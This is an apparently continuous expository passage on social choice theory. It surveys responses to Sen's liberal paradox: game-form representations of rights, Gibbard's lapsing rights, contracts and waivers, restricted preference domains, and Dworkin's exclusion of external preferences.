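Pattanaik and Xu also have doubts about the game-form approach, which Pattanaik helped create. Suppose a woman becomes a Muslim and her employer fires her. Her right to practise her religion forbids him to fire her for being a Muslim, but not for being lazy. The physical action is the same in both cases, so they can't be distinguished by a list of permissible actions.

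We could describe the actions in more detail, listing "firing her for her religion" as impermissible and "firing her for laziness" as permissible. This solves the problem, but only by including the employer's motive in the description of the action.

We could instead classify his whole plans. If she chooses between Hinduism and Islam and he then decides whether to fire her, he has four:

| Employer's plan | Permissible? |
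|---|---|
| Fire her whichever she chooses | yes |
| Keep her whichever she chooses | yes |
| Fire her only if she is a Hindu | no |
| Fire her only if she is a Muslim | no |

The table doesn't include motives, but as Pattanaik and Xu point out, we forbid the last two plans because we infer a motive from them. We ask what the employer would have done if she had chosen differently, and conclude that he is punishing her choice. In practice this is hard to establish, because we see only what he did given the religion she actually chose.

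Some rights don't raise this difficulty. If you owe someone fifty dollars and she has a right to repayment on demand, you must pay when she asks, whatever your reasons for refusing.

Another example involving an employer and a worker's religion raises a problem for effectivity functions in particular. McQuillin and Sugden imagine a mine owner and an unemployed worker under two systems of rights. In the first, a job contract may settle whether the worker goes to church, and once he has signed it he can change this only with the owner's consent. In the second, he decides about church for himself, whether or not he has a job. The worker has much more religious freedom under the second system, but both systems have the same effectivity function. Under either, he can guarantee that he doesn't attend church, if necessary by turning down the job, and he and the owner can together bring about any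 combination of work and worship. An effectivity function lists only what people can guarantee, so it doesn't show that under the first system the worker may have to give up the job to avoid church.

A full game form would show the difference, but McQuillin and Sugden think it usually contains too much detail. To represent the right of two people to agree on a price, we would have to specify every offer, counter-offer and message, even though many different ways of bargaining respect the right equally well. In *Rights as alternative game forms*, Deb (2004) distinguishes three dimensions of rights, which he calls protocol, autonomy and power. He proves that the effectivity function captures everything relevant only under a certain condition.

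### When has somebody violated a right?

Even with a complete list of permissible strategies, it may not be obvious whether someone has violated a right. Pattanaik and Xu describe an orthodox society that has just given women a legal right to leave the house unescorted. A woman decides whether to go out alone. If she does, her husband decides whether to punish her, although the law forbids him to. The numbers measure how much each of them likes each outcome.

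| | Woman | Husband |
|---|---|---|
| She stays at home | 100 | 100 |
| She goes out and he does nothing | 40 | 60 |
| She goes out and he punishes her | 10 | 80 |

The husband would punish her, so his strategy is impermissible. But she would stay at home even if he couldn't punish her, because she is orthodox too. Pattanaik and Xu don't think he has violated her right. They doubt that a court would listen to her if she complained that he was prepared to punish her for something she had no wish to do.

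With 120 in place of the 40, she would go out if she could do so safely. She still stays at home, but only because she is afraid of her husband. Pattanaik and Xu think he has violated her right this time.

In both versions the woman stays at home, so her husband never carries out his intention to punish her for going out. Only her preferences differ. Pattanaik and Xu conclude that we may need to know people's preferences to recognise a violation of a right, even if we can define the right without them. This brings them closer to Sen's view of the unconscious patient. They admit some discomfort about the orthodox wife, because her husband would violate her right if she changed her mind. A republican would go further and deny that she is free, since she can do as she likes only while her wishes happen to agree with his.

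### Prude and Lewd play a prisoner's dilemma

Like Nozick's scheme, game forms avoid the contradiction in Sen's theorem but can still lead to an outcome that both men would exchange for another. To see why, give Prude and Lewd a copy of the novel each and let each decide whether to read his own. Prude's ranking is nobody, only Prude, only Lewd, both. Lewd's is both, only Prude, only Lewd, nobody. If we write 4 for a first choice and 1 for a last choice, with Prude's number first, the game is:

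| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Prude doesn't read | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

If Lewd reads, Prude gets 2 by leaving his copy shut and 1 by reading it. If Lewd doesn't read, Prude gets 4 by leaving it shut and 3 by reading it. So Prude leaves it shut whatever Lewd does. Whatever Prude does, Lewd is likewise better off reading. Each therefore gets 2, although each would have got 3 if Prude had read his copy and Lewd had not.

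This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each player has a strategy that is best for him whatever the other does, but when both follow it, both end up worse off than if neither had. The two men reach this outcome just by using their rights, without either making a mistake or interfering with the other.

As Peleg notes, the game form for the shirts becomes a different game when the preferences change. With preferences like those above, it is a prisoner's dilemma, which corresponds to Gibbard's conflict between individual rights and the Pareto principle. When one person wants to match and the other wants to differ, it is matching pennies, which corresponds to Gibbard's cycle of wall colours.

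Matching pennies has no *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Whatever the two people are wearing, one of them would rather wear something else. Peleg proves that any game form that gives the two people exactly these powers lacks an equilibrium for the matching preferences, unless they can choose at random. A system of rights can therefore be consistent without being stable. Peleg doesn't regard the lack of an equilibrium as a paradox. People can dress without being in equilibrium, and game theorists usually deal with such games by letting players randomise.

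### What Deb, Pattanaik, Razzolini and Peleg prove

Inefficient outcomes also arise beyond the example of Prude and Lewd. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game Forms, Rights, and the Efficiency of Social Outcomes*, showed that several natural versions of Sen's paradox return when we represent rights as game forms. Peleg derives one such version, which concerns vetoes, from their work. A person can *veto* a state if he has a strategy that prevents it whatever the others do. If two people can each veto the same state, then for some preferences there is a Nash equilibrium that leads to a state everyone likes less than another.

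We can see why with a simple profile. Suppose Anna and Ben can each veto $a$. Everyone likes $a$ best and is indifferent between all the other states. If both use their vetoes, the outcome is not $a$, and neither can change that by withdrawing their own veto, because the other's is still in force. Nobody can gain by acting alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though everyone would prefer $a$.

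With shirts or books, each person can veto every state, so the result applies easily. But it shows only that *some* equilibrium is inefficient. In the profile just described, $a$ may also be an equilibrium outcome, and Anna and Ben might well reach it. Yoshihara (2005) is more optimistic about game forms for a related reason. He argues that some of them meet plausible liberal criteria and have Nash equilibria with Pareto-efficient outcomes, so liberal values and the Pareto principle are generally compatible. With the usual rules for two copies of the novel, however, the inefficient equilibrium is the only one.

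Game theorists call a game form *acceptable* if it always has an equilibrium and every equilibrium is efficient. *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* (2017) gives an example in which person 1 appoints person 2 or person 3 as king for the day, and the king picks any state he likes. Every equilibrium is efficient, but nobody has a private sphere. No single person can rule out any state, so the king can decide even the color of another person's walls.

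This happens because, as the same survey reports, two groups with no member in common can never veto the same state in an acceptable game form. Suppose there are only two people, and Anna can veto $x$. Ben then can't veto $x$, so whatever he does, Anna has a strategy that brings $x$ about. Likewise, if Ben can veto a different state $y$, he always has a strategy that brings $y$ about. Suppose Anna likes $x$ best and Ben likes $y$ best. Whatever strategies they choose, at least one of them doesn't get their favourite state and could get it by switching. So there is no equilibrium, and the game form isn't acceptable. An acceptable game form for two people therefore can't give each of them a veto over even one state.

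One could drop the efficiency requirement and require only an equilibrium. Peleg, Peters and Storcken (2001), in *Nash Consistent Representation of Constitutions*, study game forms that preserve every group's powers under a given constitution and have an equilibrium for all preferences. According to the 2017 survey, such game forms exist only if individual rights are weak, meaning that each excludes just a few states. A right to choose your own shirt excludes two of the four states, which is too many.

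Peleg also connects game forms with Sen's original theorem. He considers social choice rules that satisfy minimal liberalism and choose a state whenever everyone ranks it first among those available. The second condition is much weaker than the Pareto principle, and some rules satisfy both conditions. But Peleg proves that no game forms have equilibria that yield exactly the states such a rule selects. Any rule that has such game forms and always chooses a unanimous favourite must satisfy the full Pareto principle, so Sen's theorem rules out minimal liberalism.

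In all these equilibria, each person is assumed to act alone. Prude and Lewd would both gain from a binding contract in which Prude promises to read his copy and Lewd promises not to read his, so the outcome can depend on whether their rights include the right to sign one.

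## Giving up rights by waiver or contract

Many of Sen's critics think the paradox disappears if Prude and Lewd make a contract in which Prude promises to read his copy of the novel and Lewd promises not to read his. Sen's condition does not let Prude trade away his right. Russell Hardin, whom Chang quotes, called Sen "transparently wrong" to regard "Prude reads" as an illiberal outcome, since the right to make contracts is one of the most important rights that liberals defend.

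### Edwin, Angelina and the judge

Gibbard gave a precise version of this answer in 1974, with an example based on Gilbert and Sullivan's operetta *Trial by Jury*. Edwin has broken his promise to marry Angelina, she takes him to court, and the judge offers to marry her. *A new approach to rights in social choice theory which incorporates utilitarianism* (Barrett, Petron-Brunel and Salles, 2004) reports that Gibbard's Edwin would like to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her happily married to the judge. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, lets anyone else in the story agree with Angelina, so we can give the judge her ranking.

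| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelina | she marries Edwin | she marries the judge | both stay single |
| Edwin | both stay single | she marries Edwin | she marries the judge |
| The judge | she marries Edwin | she marries the judge | both stay single |

Edwin has a right to stay single rather than marry Angelina, so "both stay single" ranks above "she marries Edwin". Angelina has a right to marry the willing judge rather than stay single, so "she marries the judge" ranks above "both stay single". But all three people prefer her marrying Edwin to her marrying the judge, which completes a cycle like the one in the novel example.

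Barrett and colleagues argue that in practice Edwin would propose to Angelina, because he knows she will marry the judge if he stays single. She would accept, and nobody would have violated anyone's rights.

### When a right lapses

Gibbard's rule reaches the same result from the rankings alone. Suppose person $i$ has a right to $x$ over $y$ and prefers $x$.

1. Imagine that $i$ uses the right, so that society moves from $y$ to $x$.
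2. Work out where the others could take society from there. They can make any move that everyone prefers, and any move that one of them has a right to and wants.
3. If they could take society to some state other than $y$ that $i$ likes no better than $y$, the right to $x$ over $y$ lapses. Otherwise it stands, and society may not choose $y$ when $x$ is available.

In symbols, the right lapses if there is a series of such moves

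$$x \to z_1 \to z_2 \to \dots \to z_m \qquad \text{with} \quad z_m \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad y \succeq_i z_m$$

where $y \succeq_i z_m$ means that $i$ likes $y$ at least as much as $z_m$.

If Edwin insists on staying single, Angelina will use her right to marry the judge. Edwin likes that less than marrying her himself, so his right lapses. If Angelina insists on marrying the judge, everyone would prefer that she marry Edwin instead. Edwin might then break it off, but that would leave both of them single, which is no worse for her than if she had not used her right. Her right therefore stands and rules out both staying single. The unanimous preference for her marrying Edwin rules out her marrying the judge, so she marries Edwin.

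With two copies of the novel, each man loses one right. Prude loses the right not to read when Lewd isn't reading, because Lewd would respond by reading. Lewd loses the right to read when Prude is reading, because Prude would respond by shutting his book. Their remaining rights rule out both men reading and neither reading, and unanimity rules out Lewd reading alone. Prude therefore reads alone, as the contract would have required.

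As Suzumura reports, Gibbard proved that a rule can work for every profile while satisfying both this condition and the Pareto principle. To see why, suppose the two conditions ruled out every available state. Then we could keep moving from each state to one that rules it out until the moves formed a loop. Some of these moves must be uses of rights, because a loop of unanimous moves would make everyone's preferences cyclic. Suppose Anna uses a right to move society from $y$ to $x$. Her right hasn't lapsed, so she ranks every state that the others reach after $x$, except $y$ itself, above $y$. If she used a right again in the loop, she would start each time from a state she prefers to her previous starting point, and could never get back to $y$. So she uses a right only once, and $y$ is her least favourite state in the loop.

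The move that brought society to $y$ can't have been unanimous, since Anna wouldn't agree to move to her least favourite state, so it must have been a use of somebody else's right. The same reasoning applies to that person, and so on round the loop, so every move is a use of a right and nobody moves twice. Since each right changes only its holder's private matter, Anna's walls change colour once and never change back, and the loop can't close.

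Gibbard's rule differs from a contract in that it doesn't require Edwin's consent. He loses his right if the rankings show that he would do badly by insisting on it. But Gibbard calls a right "his to use or bargain away as he sees fit", which suggests that Edwin should be asked first.

### Bluffs and repairs

The rule also rewards people for lying about their preferences. In Karni's version of the story, Angelina most wants to marry Edwin, but would rather stay single than marry the judge. If she admits this, Edwin can safely insist on staying single, and he does. If she claims to prefer the judge to staying single, Edwin's right lapses and she marries Edwin.

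Edwin can bluff too, by claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. His right then stands, and unless Angelina withdraws her own claim, society chooses her marriage to the judge, the outcome they both truly like least. Gardner (1980), in *The strategic inconsistency of Paretian liberalism*, found a more general problem of this kind. He treated reporting preferences as a game whose outcomes satisfy Gibbard's condition and the strong Pareto principle, and showed that its equilibrium need not match the outcome of honest reports.

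Kelly raised a different objection, that under Gibbard's rule a right lapses even if using it would leave its holder no worse off. Suppose Anna wants her walls to match Ben's, preferably in white, and doesn't care which way they clash. Ben wants them to clash, preferably with Anna's yellow and his own white, and doesn't care which way they match. If Ben has white walls and Anna paints hers white, Ben will repaint his yellow. Anna ends up with clashing walls, which is no worse for her than having yellow walls beside Ben's white ones. Gibbard's rule still cancels her right to choose white. Kelly thought the right should lapse only if using it would leave her strictly worse off.

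Suzumura proved that this seemingly small correction brings the impossibility back. In the example, Anna has a second right, to paint her walls yellow when Ben's are yellow, and Ben has two rights to make the walls clash. None of the four rights leads to a strictly worse outcome for its holder, so Anna and Ben keep all four under Kelly's version, and the rights form Gibbard's original cycle.

Under Kelly's second correction, a person keeps a right if they could repair the damage with a further move. This preserves even more rights, so it leads to the same contradiction. Suzumura then combined the second correction with Gibbard's original test, but the impossibility remained. It also remains when only unconditional preferences are protected, if there are at least three people and the rule must also respect unanimity.

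Suzumura defends Gibbard's original test by arguing that before using a right, people would have to work out how everyone else would respond, which is hardly worth the trouble if they gain nothing by it. That seems a good reason for Anna to leave her walls alone, but it does not seem a good reason for society to disregard her choice if she changes them anyway.

People could instead decide for themselves whether to give up a right. Chang cites Kaushik Basu's *The Right to Give Up Rights* (1984) on the incentive problems that arise when waivers are voluntary. In the case of the two copies, for example, if Lewd alone gives up his right to read, neither man reads, which is Prude's favourite outcome. If Prude alone gives up his right to refuse, both can read, which is Lewd's favourite. So each would like the other to waive his right first, and would then have no reason to waive his own.

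### Buying the only copy

A contract solves this problem by making each man's promise conditional on the other's. It also lets them use money. The economist Pedro Schwartz, writing for Econlib, imagines that Lewd owns the only copy on the market. Before reading it, Lewd sells it to Prude for a considerable price, and Prude keeps it locked away.

Suppose Lewd values reading the book at 20 dollars, and Prude would pay up to 50 to keep it from him. At a price of 35, both gain. If Prude had owned the book from the start, he would have kept it, because Lewd wouldn't offer enough to buy it. Either way it ends up in Prude's drawer, and ownership affects only who pays. Schwartz compares this to the work of Ronald Coase, an economist known for the idea that if entitlements are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome whoever holds the entitlement at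 first. (The example assumes that owning the book doesn't change what either man thinks it is worth.)

Schwartz says that property resolves the paradox, but he has also added outcomes to the list. "Nobody reads" was Lewd's least favourite outcome, and he accepts it only because it now comes with 35 dollars. If descriptions of social states include money, Sen's theorem applies to the longer list too. Property and contract give people a way to reach an outcome without a social ranking.

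The economist James Buchanan also answered Sen. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* treats rights as sets of permissible actions, as the game-form approach does. People's separate choices can then lead to a result that nobody wants, which gives them a reason to bargain.

But bargaining usually takes time and effort, and it can fail. If Lewd insists that the book is worth 60 dollars to him, hoping for a better price, Prude may walk away from a sale that would have helped them both. Bargaining gets harder with more people. Suppose that 200 neighbours would each give a dollar to stop Lewd reading, and that he would accept 100. The neighbours are willing to give more than enough between them, but each does best by letting the others pay, so the collection may fail. Someone could organise it, but that takes time, and the organiser might have to threaten the neighbours who won't contribute.

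According to Chang, Peter Bernholz thought Sen's proof established only that society should sometimes use decision rules other than liberalism. Coase's idea supports this conclusion if bargaining is too costly, because a rule may then have to produce the outcome that people would otherwise have reached by contract.

### Who checks that Prude is reading?

Sen pointed out that Lewd may be unable to make sure that Prude reads the book once he has it. If each has a copy, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each gains by cheating. With only one copy, Lewd keeps his side of the bargain by handing it over, but Prude can still leave it unread. To enforce the contract, somebody would have to watch Prude at home, which should trouble anyone who wants to protect private reading, and even then the observer couldn't be sure that he was taking anything in.

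Chang replies that Sen has raised a practical difficulty, which limits what society can achieve but doesn't affect which outcome is best. Sen accepts that a trade might be good even if it never takes place. But the inspector is part of the social state too. "Prude reads at home" and "Prude reads at home with an inspector beside him" are different states, and the two men may agree that the first is better than Lewd reading but not that the second is. If so, the Pareto principle doesn't favour the contract they can actually make.

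Prude and Lewd might find a gentler way to enforce their contract. Prude could leave 50 dollars with a friend, who would return the money once Prude had answered some questions about the plot. It is harder to check that Lewd hasn't read the novel, since he can easily pretend not to know how it ends.

Suzumura considers whether the two could keep to a swap without enforcement. In Nigel Howard's theory of metagames, each player chooses a policy for responding to the other's policy, rather than just an action. If each can predict the other's policy, two outcomes are stable for both. In one, they do as they like, so Lewd reads and Prude doesn't. In the other, they swap, so Prude reads and Lewd doesn't, and only this outcome is efficient. Neither man needs to know the other's preferences, but both need a lot of foresight. The scheme also doesn't work when Anna wants matching walls and Ben wants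 clashing ones.

### Reasons to refuse a good deal

Sen also doubted that the two men would want such a contract. Lewd may enjoy the thought of Prude's discomfort and still think that what Prude reads is none of his business. Prude may likewise think that what Lewd reads is none of his. As Sen puts it, if people value minding their own business, "that odd contract need not in fact materialize".

Brian Barry argued that liberalism protects a person's sphere from unwanted interference but doesn't stop the person from using it in trade. Sen replied that the issue was whether people would seek the contract, not whether they were allowed to make it. I may have a right to spend my savings on lottery tickets, and you can respect that right while thinking I'm a fool to use it this way. Barry can separate a right from our approval of its use and say that liberalism doesn't determine whether Lewd should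 sign, even if Lewd has other reasons not to.

If Lewd refuses, he reads the novel himself. Does this violate the Pareto principle? Chang thinks not, because Lewd has shown that, all things considered, he prefers this outcome. Sen thinks that it still can, because both men might be happier with the swap, or desire it more, even though one of them declines it on principle. According to Dennis Mueller, the answer depends on whether we count Lewd's liberal values as part of his preferences or as a constraint on them. (Mueller, Buchanan and Sen also took part in a debate on Sen's liberalism in the journal *Analyse & Kritik* in 1996, which *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* reviews.)

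Chang argues that we shouldn't care much about a Pareto principle that ignores people's moral reasons for refusing things. Suppose the only member of a society would enjoy a book but gives it up for moral reasons. A Pareto principle based on enjoyment alone would favour her reading it, while respecting her liberty would mean leaving her alone. Chang seems right that this conflict is hardly worrying. But if every refusal made for moral reasons counts as a preference, his Pareto principle can no longer be used to criticise such refusals, however much happiness is lost.

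Lewd still has to decide whether to offer the deal, which Sen calls a "dilemma of personal behaviour". Chang says that Lewd can't refuse out of respect for Prude's right, because Prude wants to give it up. On Chang's view, Lewd's only reason to refuse would be to keep his own freedom to read, which he values less than getting Prude to read. This seems to overlook that Lewd might not want to be someone who bargains for another person's discomfort, a reason that need not involve either man's rights.

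### Does the answer provide a ranking?

D. K. Osborne argued that Sen's two principles could never conflict, because the Pareto principle applies when people agree and the liberal principle when they disagree. Sen replied that the cycle combines judgments about several pairs of states, so the result can be inconsistent even if the two principles never apply to the same pair. Chang tries to save Osborne's idea by adding that the liberal principle no longer applies to a pair when the person who holds the right wants to give up that right.

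But what the holder wants depends on the other options. Gibbard's rule gives these results for Edwin and Angelina:

| Available outcomes | Society chooses |
|---|---|
| both single, or she marries Edwin | both single |
| both single, or she marries the judge | she marries the judge |
| she marries Edwin, or she marries the judge | she marries Edwin |
| all three | she marries Edwin |

The judge's presence changes society's choice between two outcomes in which he doesn't marry anyone. No fixed ranking of the three outcomes produces these choices, because the first three rows form a cycle.

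Karni shows that this isn't limited to the example. Suppose society's choice must depend only on people's preferences among the available options, and must stay the same when options it didn't choose are removed. Then no rule that respects unanimity can give one person an alienable right over some pair of options and another person alienable rights over all the pairs in their own private sphere. Karni concludes that if the chosen states are supposed to be just, justice depends on which states are available.

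Barrett and colleagues use an example to explain why the available options matter. Angelina gets 10 units of utility from marrying Edwin, 5 from marrying the judge and 0 from staying single. Edwin gets 10 if both stay single, 5 if he marries her and 0 if the judge does. Barrett and colleagues ignore any utility that someone gains by violating a right. If the only alternative to staying single is for Angelina and Edwin to marry, they assume that a marriage would mean she had forced him. Her 10 units then don't count, so the marriage yields 5 units, compared with 10 if both stay single. If she could also marry the judge, Edwin proposes willingly, and their marriage yields 15.

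This makes sense if we want to know what free people would do or what they could fairly complain about. It is less helpful for judging which outcome is better, since the same wedding seems to become better or worse depending on whether the judge is available to marry. Gibbard gives up the idea that a right fixes the order of two states once and for all. He also lets unanimous preferences override rights whenever the two conflict, which Sen finds hard to justify. Chang replies that the preferences that prevail belong to the holders of the rights, who themselves care more about each other's reading than about their own. This is a fair answer when they have agreed to the trade, but a weaker one when the trade is imposed by a rule, because a liberal's reason to respect the contract was that they had chosen it.

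### Rights that nobody may sell

Waivers also can't resolve a conflict over a right that its holder may not give up. Mill denied that freedom includes selling oneself into slavery, and many countries forbid people to sell their votes. A ban on selling votes needn't conflict with the Pareto principle, because a sale harms other voters, so not everyone prefers it. The secret ballot also discourages these sales, because a buyer who can't check how someone votes has little reason to pay. Sen found the same difficulty of checking compliance in Prude's contract.

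Other cases involve only the two people who want to trade, as in the earlier example of the mine owner who wants a job contract to settle whether a worker goes to church. Suppose the owner and the worker value the outcomes as follows.

| | Worker | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Job, with the worker free to go to church | 10 | 7 |
| Job, with no church | 6 | 9 |
| No job | 3 | 5 |

If the worker can sign away his right, the owner will offer him the job only if he agrees to stay away from church, and the worker will take it for 6 units. If the right is inalienable, the owner still prefers to hire him, so the worker gets 10 and is better off because he can't trade the right away.

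Now let the first outcome be worth only 4 to the owner, because he strongly dislikes employing churchgoers. If the right is inalienable, he hires nobody. The worker gets 3 and the owner 5, although the contract would have given them 6 and 9.

Chang allows that a liberal might block a contract that doesn't reflect what someone would want with full information and careful thought. Such a contract may not make the person better off, and the Pareto principle needn't favour it if the principle is applied to considered preferences. But the worker may have thought carefully and still want the job. Anyone who would stop him from signing, when nobody else is affected, has to side with Sen against the Pareto principle.

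## Discounting preferences about other people's private lives

Prude and Lewd would have nothing to trade if each cared only about his own reading. Some writers therefore attribute the paradox to preferences about other people's private lives, and try to keep both the rights and the Pareto principle. They can restrict the domain to profiles in which no one has such preferences, or they can allow all preferences but leave some out of the social ranking.

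### How nosy is too nosy?

A restricted domain needs a test for which rankings to exclude, and Julian Blau proposed one in 1975. As Suzumura explains it, a person is *meddlesome* if his preference over his own protected pair is weaker than his opposition to the other person's preference over theirs. Blau judges strength from the order of the ranking alone. In Sen's proof with four states, person 1 has a right over $x$ and $y$, person 2 has a right over $z$ and $w$ and prefers $z$, and person 1's ranking is

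$$w \succ_1 x \succ_1 y \succ_1 z$$

In person 1's ranking, his own pair, $x$ and $y$, lies between $w$ and $z$, which he and person 2 rank in opposite orders. Whatever numbers we use to represent his ranking, the gap between $w$ and $z$ must be bigger than the gap between $x$ and $y$. Person 2 ranks the states $y, z, w, x$, so his own pair, $z$ and $w$, lies between the two states in person 1's pair. Prude and Lewd are meddlesome too, although their pairs share a state. Prude ranks one state in Lewd's pair first and the other last, so the gap between them is bigger than the gap between the states in Prude's own pair.

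If there are only two people, each with a right over one pair, the paradox arises only when both are meddlesome. A cycle must use both rights, because if it used only person 1's, he would agree with every step, and his own ranking has no cycles. So both people must agree on the steps that link the two rights, from $y$ to $z$ and from $w$ to $x$. They must therefore have exactly the rankings in Sen's proof, where both are meddlesome.

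Three people can produce a cycle even if none of them is meddlesome in Blau's sense. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each gain 3 units from having their favourite colour on their own walls, and lose 2 units for each neighbour who does the same.

| Who has their favourite colour | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Anna and Ben | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| all three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

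Anna's right puts the second row above the first, Ben's puts the third above the second, and Clara's puts the fourth above the third. Everyone also prefers the first row to the fourth, which completes a cycle. Nobody is meddlesome, because a loss of 2 can't enclose a gain of 3. But each person loses 4 in total from their two neighbours' walls, which exceeds the gain of 3. On a street of 41 people, a loss of 0.08 units per neighbour would be enough, since 40 × 0.08 is 3.2. A rule that excludes only Blau's meddlers will therefore not prevent the paradox in a society of three or more people.

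### Restrictions that work for any number of people

Hammond's condition is much stricter. Preferences are *privately oriented* if each person is indifferent to how others use their rights. If $x_0$ again stands for the impersonal features of a state and $x_i$ for person $i$'s private one, this means that

$$x_0 = y_0 \ \text{ and } \ x_i = y_i \;\Rightarrow\; x \sim_i y$$

where $x \sim_i y$ means that person $i$ is indifferent between $x$ and $y$. If everyone is like this, using a right makes its holder better off and leaves everyone else indifferent, while a unanimous change makes everyone better off. No series of such changes can lead back to its starting point, because somebody would have gained along the way and nobody would have lost. So rights and the Pareto principle never conflict, however many people there are.

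Hardly anyone has privately oriented preferences, because they require indifference to other people's private lives. A father who is glad that his adult daughter has taken up the cello does not meet this requirement. In an abstract on the University of Warwick's website, Hammond traces Sen's paradox to a conflict between the Pareto principle and people's rights to create negative externalities, which are unwanted effects of one person's choice on others. Assuming that everyone has privately oriented preferences rules out these effects.

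In 1981, Gaertner and Krüger looked for a weaker restriction and required preferences to be *self-supporting*. This means, roughly, that a person's wishes about their own private matter aren't overridden by their wishes about other people's. A simple way to guarantee this is for everyone to put their own walls first. Anna may care about Ben's walls, but she would never accept a colour she likes less on her own to change his. Then nobody's own walls get worse in a unanimous change or when somebody else uses a right. If someone used a right to improve their own walls, the improvement would never be undone, so a series of changes that returned to its start couldn't include one. Unanimous preferences can't form a cycle by themselves, so no cycle is possible. Prude fails this test because he would read the book to keep it from Lewd.

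*On the possibility of Paretian liberalism* (2023) notes that self-supporting preferences are enough to avoid Sen's result and compares them with a similar condition that Dougherty and Edward had just proposed. Self-supporting preferences also have an advantage over Gibbard's waivers, under which Angelina could make Edwin's right lapse by lying about her preferences. Whether Edwin's preferences are self-supporting depends only on Edwin.

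In a related proposal from 1979, David Austen-Smith suggested that Sen's original conditions could be satisfied if rights were assigned fairly, which roughly means that nobody would rather have somebody else's rights. In *Envy-free rights assignments and self-oriented preferences*, Gaertner points out that this fails when people have rights over more than one pair of alternatives. He restores the result by requiring preferences to be self-oriented and to meet a further condition.

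All these results show when a society is free of the paradox, but not what a society that includes Prude should do. One could grant rights only to people whose preferences satisfy the restriction. But then Prude could lose his right to refuse a book because of his opinions about what Lewd reads, and liberals don't usually make a person's freedom depend on having tolerant opinions.

### Sen's rule: preferences their holders don't want counted

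Sen's own rule, from *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights*, lets people withdraw some of their preferences from the social choice. A *liberal*, in Sen's sense, withdraws any that conflict with what other people want in their own private spheres. Suzumura states the rule formally, and the case of the novel illustrates it.

1. Collect the preferences that people have over their own pairs. Prude puts "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", and Lewd puts "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
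2. Extend these to a complete ranking $R$. Here there is only one, with "Lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" third.
3. A liberal asks society to count only the part of his own ranking $R_i$ that agrees with $R$:

$$R_i^* = R_i \cap R$$

Suppose Prude is a liberal and Lewd isn't.

| Prude prefers | Does $R$ agree? | Does Prude want it counted? |
|---|---|---|
| nobody reading to reading it himself | yes | yes |
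| nobody reading to Lewd reading | no | no |
| reading it himself to Lewd reading | no | no |

Sen then applies the Pareto principle only to preferences that people want counted. Lewd still wants his preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads" counted, but Prude no longer wants the same preference counted, so the principle doesn't require that ranking. The two rights alone then rank "Lewd reads" highest. If Lewd were the liberal instead, he would ask society to count only his preference for reading the book himself over nobody reading it, and the result would be the same.

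Sen proved that one liberal is enough to avoid the conflict in a society of any size, as long as the rights are coherent. The Pareto principle requires everyone's agreement, so one person can keep it from applying by withholding theirs. The liberal sacrifices nothing in his own sphere, since he never withdraws a preference over his own protected pair. But Prude still ends up with the outcome he likes least, and if neither he nor Lewd is willing to accept this, the paradox remains. This fits Sen's earlier suggestion that liberty may depend more on people respecting one another's choices than on any rule.

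The second step can also leave the liberal many rankings to choose from. In Sen's proof with four states, the two rights put $x$ above $y$ and $z$ above $w$, and thirteen complete rankings respect both, counting those with ties. Suzumura shows that if person 1 is the liberal and uses the ranking $x, y, z, w$, society chooses $x$. If person 2 is the liberal and uses $z, w, x, y$, society chooses $z$. Person 2 likes $x$ least of all four states and person 1 likes $z$ least, so the choice of ranking can determine which of them gets their worst state, and neither right settles that choice. Suzumura allows a "well-informed umpire" to choose the ranking for liberals who don't know everyone else's rights and wishes, which gives the umpire considerable power.

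Suzumura extends the rule to Gibbard's rights, which protect only unconditional preferences. If Anna likes white walls, Ben likes yellow, and each cares more about the other's walls than their own, one liberal is enough under his rule to let each have the colour they like. Gibbard's rule gives each the colour they dislike, because both prefer that to each getting the colour they like. Suzumura finds this result hard to accept, but grants that it fits a libertarian tradition of free contract.

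### Leaving out external preferences

Others want society to ignore certain preferences even when the people who hold them want them counted. Robert Goodin called this "laundering preferences". The best-known version comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished *personal preferences*, about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external preferences*, about what other people get. For example, a white applicant may favour a state law school's policy of excluding black applicants because it improves his own chances of a place, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that the only defensible form of utilitarianism counts personal preferences alone.

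His reason was that counting external preferences amounts to counting some people twice. Suppose Anna and Ben both want the last plot in a community garden. It is worth 5 units to Anna and 4 to Ben, but three neighbours, who don't garden themselves, prefer Ben, and each would gain 1 unit if he got it. The total is then 7 for Ben and 5 for Anna, so Anna loses the plot because she is less popular. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving the neighbours out is a kind of undercounting, since their wishes then count for nothing. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting begs the question, because it assumes that the neighbours' wishes shouldn't have counted.

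Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase to summarise his argument, which rests on equality. A Nazi who wants Jews to have less of what they want rejects the utilitarian principle that everyone's preferences matter equally. Dworkin thought a utilitarian could not consistently stay neutral about such a preference. Chang doubts there is a contradiction, since a utilitarian can think a theory false, argue against it and still count the wishes of people who believe it. But that utilitarian becomes partly a "political pollster" and may have to make some people worse off because a view he thinks baseless is popular.

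Giving such preferences less weight isn't enough, as Chang also notes. In the earlier example, the gains from expulsion exceeded the losses once there were 1,001 Nazis per victim. If society gave those gains a hundredth of their normal weight, it would take 100,001 Nazis per victim, but the calculation would still favour expulsion once there were that many.

The economist John Harsanyi drew the line elsewhere, excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He kept altruistic ones, since most people care about their family and friends as well as themselves. His utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and he saw no reason to help people act on ill will.

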